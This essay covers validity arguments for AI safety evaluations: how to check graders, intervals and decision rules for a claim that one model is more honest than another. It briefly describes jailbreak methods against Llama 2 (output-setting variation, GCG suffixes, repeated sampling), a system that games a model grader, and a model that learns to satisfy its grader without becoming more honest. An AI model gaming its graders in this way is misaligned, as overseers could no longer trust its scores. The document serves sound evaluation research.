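Each inference needs a warrant (the general claim that justifies the step), evidence for that warrant, and a check on rival explanations. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt the method to machine-learning benchmarks and repeat Kane's comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail even if the other steps are sound. If each of the four steps independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only 66%.

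Strong evidence for one step of a validity argument can't make up for a failure in another. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) applies this to automated scoring. If the scorer is biased against a group of test takers, the argument weakens, however good the evidence for the later steps.

### A worked argument for releasing model B

Suppose models A and B answered the same 400 questions, and a model grader labelled each answer "honest" or "misleading". It labelled 324 of A's answers and 348 of B's as honest. The claim is that B is more honest than A, so B may be released.

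| Step | Warrant | Evidence | Rival explanation | Result that would defeat the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The labels fit the definition of honesty, and the grader makes the same errors on both models | Human labels for a sample from each model; the grader's invariance and construct sensitivity | B writes more polished prose | The grader passes more of B's misleading answers than of A's |
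| Generalization | B would also lead on similar questions, with other graders and on other runs | An interval for the lead; a second grader; repeated runs | The questions happened to suit B | The lead vanishes on new questions or with another grader |
| Extrapolation | B would also lead in real use | Human labels for realistic conversations | The test covers only short factual questions | B misleads users more often than A in long conversations |
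| Decision | B is honest enough for its intended use, and releasing it does more good than harm | A threshold set in advance; results for other kinds of harm | A was never honest enough to serve as the standard | B misses the threshold, or does worse than A on something more serious |

The scoring step can fail even if the grader looks good on average. Suppose that 75% of each model's answers are really honest, and that the grader accepts 96% of the honest answers from either model. If it also accepts 36% of A's misleading answers and 60% of B's, the measured scores will be

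$$\text{A: } 0.75 \times 0.96 + 0.25 \times 0.36 = 81\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.75 \times 0.96 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 87\%$$

B's whole lead would then come from misleading answers that the grader missed. Adjusting the scores for length or formatting might remove some of the lead, but only if those features explain why the grader missed those answers.

Kane illustrates generalization by pointing out that people say "John got a 60 on the placement test" without mentioning the date, the room or the professor who scored it. They assume these details don't matter. "B scored 87%" similarly leaves out the choice of questions, the grader's version and the wording of its instructions.

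The number of questions can also give false confidence. If the 800 answers were independent, the 95% interval for B's 6-point lead would run from about 1 to 11 points. But suppose the developer wrote only 40 scenarios and made ten variants of each. If a model's results on variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 questions carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. The interval then runs from about −3 to 15 points, so B might not be ahead at all. (Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow both intervals.)

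Extrapolation is harder because no statistical formula covers the difference between a test and real life. Freiesleben and Zezulka's case study of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, suggests that some conclusions extrapolate better than others. When researchers recreated ImageNet's test set by the original method, models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings were also fairly stable on other sets of images. If honesty tests behave similarly, "B is more honest than A" will be a safer conclusion than "B is honest 87% of the time". But ImageNet scores don't depend on a grader's reaction to prose, so an evaluator would have to check whether honesty rankings are equally stable.

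The decision step requires more than a ranking, because B can be more honest than A and still not be honest enough to give medical advice. The developer needs either the absolute rate, which is the less secure of the two conclusions, or other evidence that B meets the required standard.

The scale of use also matters. If A misleads users in 4% of 1 million conversations a month, and B would do so in 3% of 2 million, releasing B raises the number of misleading conversations from 40,000 to 60,000. The extra conversations may also do a lot of good, so the increase alone doesn't rule out releasing B, but an honesty score isn't enough to decide. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a decision rule should be fair across subgroups and have no harmful effects on the wider system. A model that is more honest in English and less honest in Telugu could fail the fairness condition.

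Retraining is the counterpart to the remedial algebra course. A developer who retrains a failing model assumes that this will make the model more honest. If the retraining only teaches the model to satisfy the grader, the model will pass next time without being more honest.

When evidence counts against a step in the argument, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports and then checking it again. If the developer has no evidence about long conversations, the claim could become "B gives misleading answers to short factual questions in English less often than A". That narrower claim might justify using B in a search tool while its release as a general assistant waits for more evidence.

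### Separating the definition from the instrument

People who disagree about an honesty score may disagree about what honesty is or about whether the test measures it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a framework from social science that keeps these disputes apart. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "honesty".
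2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which names the observable things that count as evidence.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures that record those things, such as a rubric, a grader and a formula for combining its verdicts.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses which groups to cover, then lists specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The systematized concept is the number of times these patterns occur. The evaluator decides who will count them and writes the instructions only after defining this concept.

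Wallach and colleagues argue that this order lets more people take part. Someone from one of the groups who knows nothing about classifiers can still object that the list leaves out slurs. If the definition exists only inside a grader's prompt, that person may never get the chance to object.

The distinction also explains why better grading can't settle the earlier disagreement about financial advice, in which the graders applied different definitions of safety. But if a bank defines unsafe advice as advice that omits a material risk, and a grader overlooks such omissions, the fault is in the instrument and a better rubric may help.

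Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to question a measurement's validity, several of which are easy to apply to honesty scores. The scores have content validity if the questions cover all the important parts of honesty, including not misleading by omission. They have convergent validity if they agree with other measures of honesty, and discriminant validity if they are distinct from measures of other things, such as knowledge. They have predictive validity if they forecast how the model will behave later.

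Model-graded benchmarks may agree partly because models grade them, so agreement between a model-graded benchmark and one that checks the tested model's statements against its own beliefs would be better convergent evidence.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Safety evaluators often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that attackers got a model to help with. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the same measurement theory to these rates. They consider a comparison meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and estimate them accurately.

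One comparison that fails the first condition is between two ways of breaking the safeguards of Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model. Generation Exploitation varies settings such as the randomness of the output, while GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The study that introduced Generation Exploitation reported success rates of 89% for it and 31% for GCG.

But that study gave the methods very different numbers of chances. For each request, Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG produced a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

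$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

The reported rates therefore don't show which method is more effective per attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the exact gap means little, but a new attack method should beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

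Honesty scores have the same problem. A model that lies in 10% of attempts will look much less honest if the evaluator counts it as lying whenever any of ten attempts contains a lie. Either measure could be useful, but models should be compared using the same one.

The second condition can fail because of the requests or the grader. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

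Grader errors can distort the comparison even if the grader is equally accurate on both models. In one of their examples, attacks really succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected success rates are still 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | Successful attacks counted as successes | Failed attacks counted as successes | Measured success rate |
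|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Second model | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The grader misses more successful attacks on the first model and raises more false alarms about the second. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method.

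Researchers found that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and that this rarely happened with other models. This may be a real case of construct-irrelevant variance.

The two conditions matter when someone uses a rate to claim that one model or safeguard is better than another. They don't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because a single response with working instructions for a dangerous weapon shows that a model can produce them, whatever the success rate.

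### How much evidence published benchmarks provide

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions. Several of their findings correspond to steps in a validity argument:

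| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks | Related step |
|---|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% | Needed for every step |
| Used a language model as a grader for at least some answers | 17.1% | Scoring |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% | Generalization |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | Extrapolation |
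| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | Any step |

Of the benchmarks that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a concept on which experts have no settled view. Bean and colleagues name harmlessness as an example. Any safety evaluation has to choose a definition, so using a contested one is not a fault in itself, but it makes it more important to state the choice.

The low figure for statistics is the most surprising, because a confidence interval is among the easiest evidence to provide. Five in six benchmarks gave readers no formal way to tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

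The figure for validity evidence may be too high, because it includes cases where authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also required judgment, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement, averaging 0.52 after correction for chance.

The review covers papers published from 2018 to 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so its percentages don't describe the internal tests developers use to make release decisions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, still describes attention to construct validity as limited, but it relies on earlier work and provides no new count.

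### Why the argument expires when the score becomes a target

Evidence for a validity argument comes from particular models under particular conditions. If developers train models to raise the score, a surface feature that used to accompany quality may stop accompanying it. Essay scoring faced this problem earlier, because students have a reason to look for ways to raise their marks.

Test-takers can memorise formulaic padding, known as shell language, that fits almost any topic. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a tool to detect it and tried the tool on more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. They then had a selection of the essays rescored and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. But the original scores were more lenient than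 the new ones, and differences in leniency are another source of construct-irrelevant variance.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an earlier study in which experts tried to trick e-rater, the automated scorer of the testing company ETS. At the time, they could get an undeserved high score just by repeating the same paragraphs, but found it harder to get an undeserved low one.

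The BABEL generator, a program built to expose such weaknesses, turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long, rare words. One essay that Cahill and colleagues generated from "snow" and "holidays" includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" They expected e-rater to score these essays highly because it measured features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation.

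A scorer that rewards long, varied and grammatical sentences implicitly assumes that the writer is also trying to say something. This assumption is reasonable for students who write in good faith but false for the BABEL generator, so e-rater's agreement with human scorers on ordinary essays is not evidence that its scores for BABEL essays are valid.

Cahill and colleagues trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. On 434,656 real submissions it flagged only 76, and human experts had already given all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. The result is strong but narrow, because a detector trained on one generator's output may not catch other tricks, and they warn developers to keep looking for new ones. They also tested a more general measure, which checks whether the words in an essay belong together. It separated the two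 groups less cleanly, and its performance varied with the writing task.

Not every trick works on every scorer. In one study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80–90% of the essays. Another study found that three automated scorers of short answers differed greatly in how easily simple strategies fooled them, and that nobody could have predicted this from their design alone. An evaluator therefore has to attack the actual grader to learn which tricks work on it.

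A system can also exploit a model grader by using it directly. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a 2024 competition for search systems. Two researchers knew that the organisers were using a model grader called UMBRELA, so they submitted a system that reordered its search results according to UMBRELA's output. The system rated well, but its score mostly reflected UMBRELA's consistency with its own output.

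Thomas and colleagues don't think banning model graders would solve the problem, because human judgments can be wrong too. They recommend measuring how closely any evaluation matches the judgment of people who actually need the answer, and improving the evaluation as scores approach the maximum. They also point out that an evaluation has traditionally had far more time and information than the system it evaluates, an advantage developers give up when they build the grader into the system.

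To test the claim about model B, the developer could keep a second grader and a set of questions out of training. If B leads A by 6 points according to the grader used in training, but by only 1 point according to the second grader and human experts, most of the lead probably comes from fitting the first grader. The second grader's known biases must differ from the first's, and it loses its value once developers use its scores to choose between training runs.

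### Objections to validity arguments

Some theorists disagree with Kane about what validity is a property of. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the main alternative, which they trace to Borsboom and colleagues in 2004. On this view, validity is a property of the test and depends on a causal connection between the attribute and the scores. If models have no stable attribute that corresponds to "honesty", the test has nothing to measure, however well organised the validity argument is.

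A model might be truthful about geography, evasive about its own instructions and misleading when a user pushes back, without a common cause. An overall honesty score could still summarise the model's behaviour in the test, but it would be a poor basis for predicting its behaviour in a new kind of conversation.

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views complementary, because the causal view concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how to justify a conclusion. The causal view also helps an evaluator decide what evidence to collect, because it requires two causal connections, one from the model's honesty to its answers and one from the honesty of the answers to the scores. Paired edits test only the second. To test the first, an evaluator could train a model in a way that should make it more or less honest and see whether its answers change across several kinds of question.

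In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a particular purpose. An honesty score could correctly rank model B above model A, and releasing B could still be a mistake for commercial or legal reasons. Calling the score "invalid" for those reasons would be confusing.

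Keeping the decision as a separate step answers much of this objection. Evaluators can take responsibility for the first three steps and leave the fourth, the decision, to the people accountable for the release. Having somebody justify the decision matters more than settling whether the word "validity" should cover it.

A theory of human testing also may not apply to language models at all, because many tests for people rely on facts about people. For example, a person who can answer hard questions in pharmacology will usually know when to send someone to hospital, because medical students learn both. A model's abilities may not go together in the same way. Bean and colleagues also note that exams for people rarely repeat a question in several phrasings. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so a benchmark built from exam questions may miss an important weakness.

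It can also be unclear which system a score describes. The same model may be more or less honest with different hidden instructions, so a score for the model alone may not apply to a product built on it.

These are good reasons not to copy the conclusions of human testing, but they don't undermine Kane's method, which requires evaluators to state such assumptions and test them. Models are also easier to experiment on than people. James had to wait two months for teachers to forget their first grades. An evaluator can give a model 50 versions of the same question, each in a new conversation, so that no version affects the answer to another.

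The last objection is that validation takes too much work. Kane acknowledges that the number of possible studies is practically infinite, and a developer with a release date can't run them all. Kane recommends beginning with the weakest assumption. For model B, that might be the assumption that the grader makes the same errors on both models. If three people label 200 answers from each model and spend three minutes on each answer, the work takes 60 hours. If a quarter of the answers are misleading, this gives about 50 misleading answers per model. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large gap, like the one between 36% and 60%, but would often miss a gap of 10 points.

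The evidence needed should also depend on the stakes. A team choosing which of two training runs to continue may need only the scoring and generalization steps, since a mistake would waste some computing time. A public release needs all four steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that broader conclusions require stronger conditions and more evidence, so a developer who can't gather more evidence can make a narrower claim.

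### A reporting checklist

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their own checklist, and suggest publishing the answers with an explanation for each item skipped. A safety evaluation could do the same with this shorter list:

1. **Claim:** the exact conclusion and the decision it supports, including the uses and languages it covers.
2. **Definition:** what the construct includes and leaves out, and which surface features count as irrelevant.
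3. **Questions:** where they came from, how many distinct scenarios they contain, how many attempts each model had and how the evaluator combined them.
4. **Grader:** its name and version, full instructions and settings, any reference answers, and any role that it or a related model played in training the models under test.
5. **Grader errors:** both error rates for each model, the number of human labels behind them, and the results of paired edits with the noise floor.
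6. **Results:** scores with intervals, before and after any adjustment, with evasions and refusals reported separately.
7. **Real use:** the evidence that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour outside it.
8. **Decision rule:** the threshold, who set it, and whether they did so before seeing the results.
9. **Weakest step:** the rival explanation that the evaluator was least able to rule out.
10. **Expiry:** the changes that would require new evidence, such as a new grader version, a new use, or training on the grader's scores.
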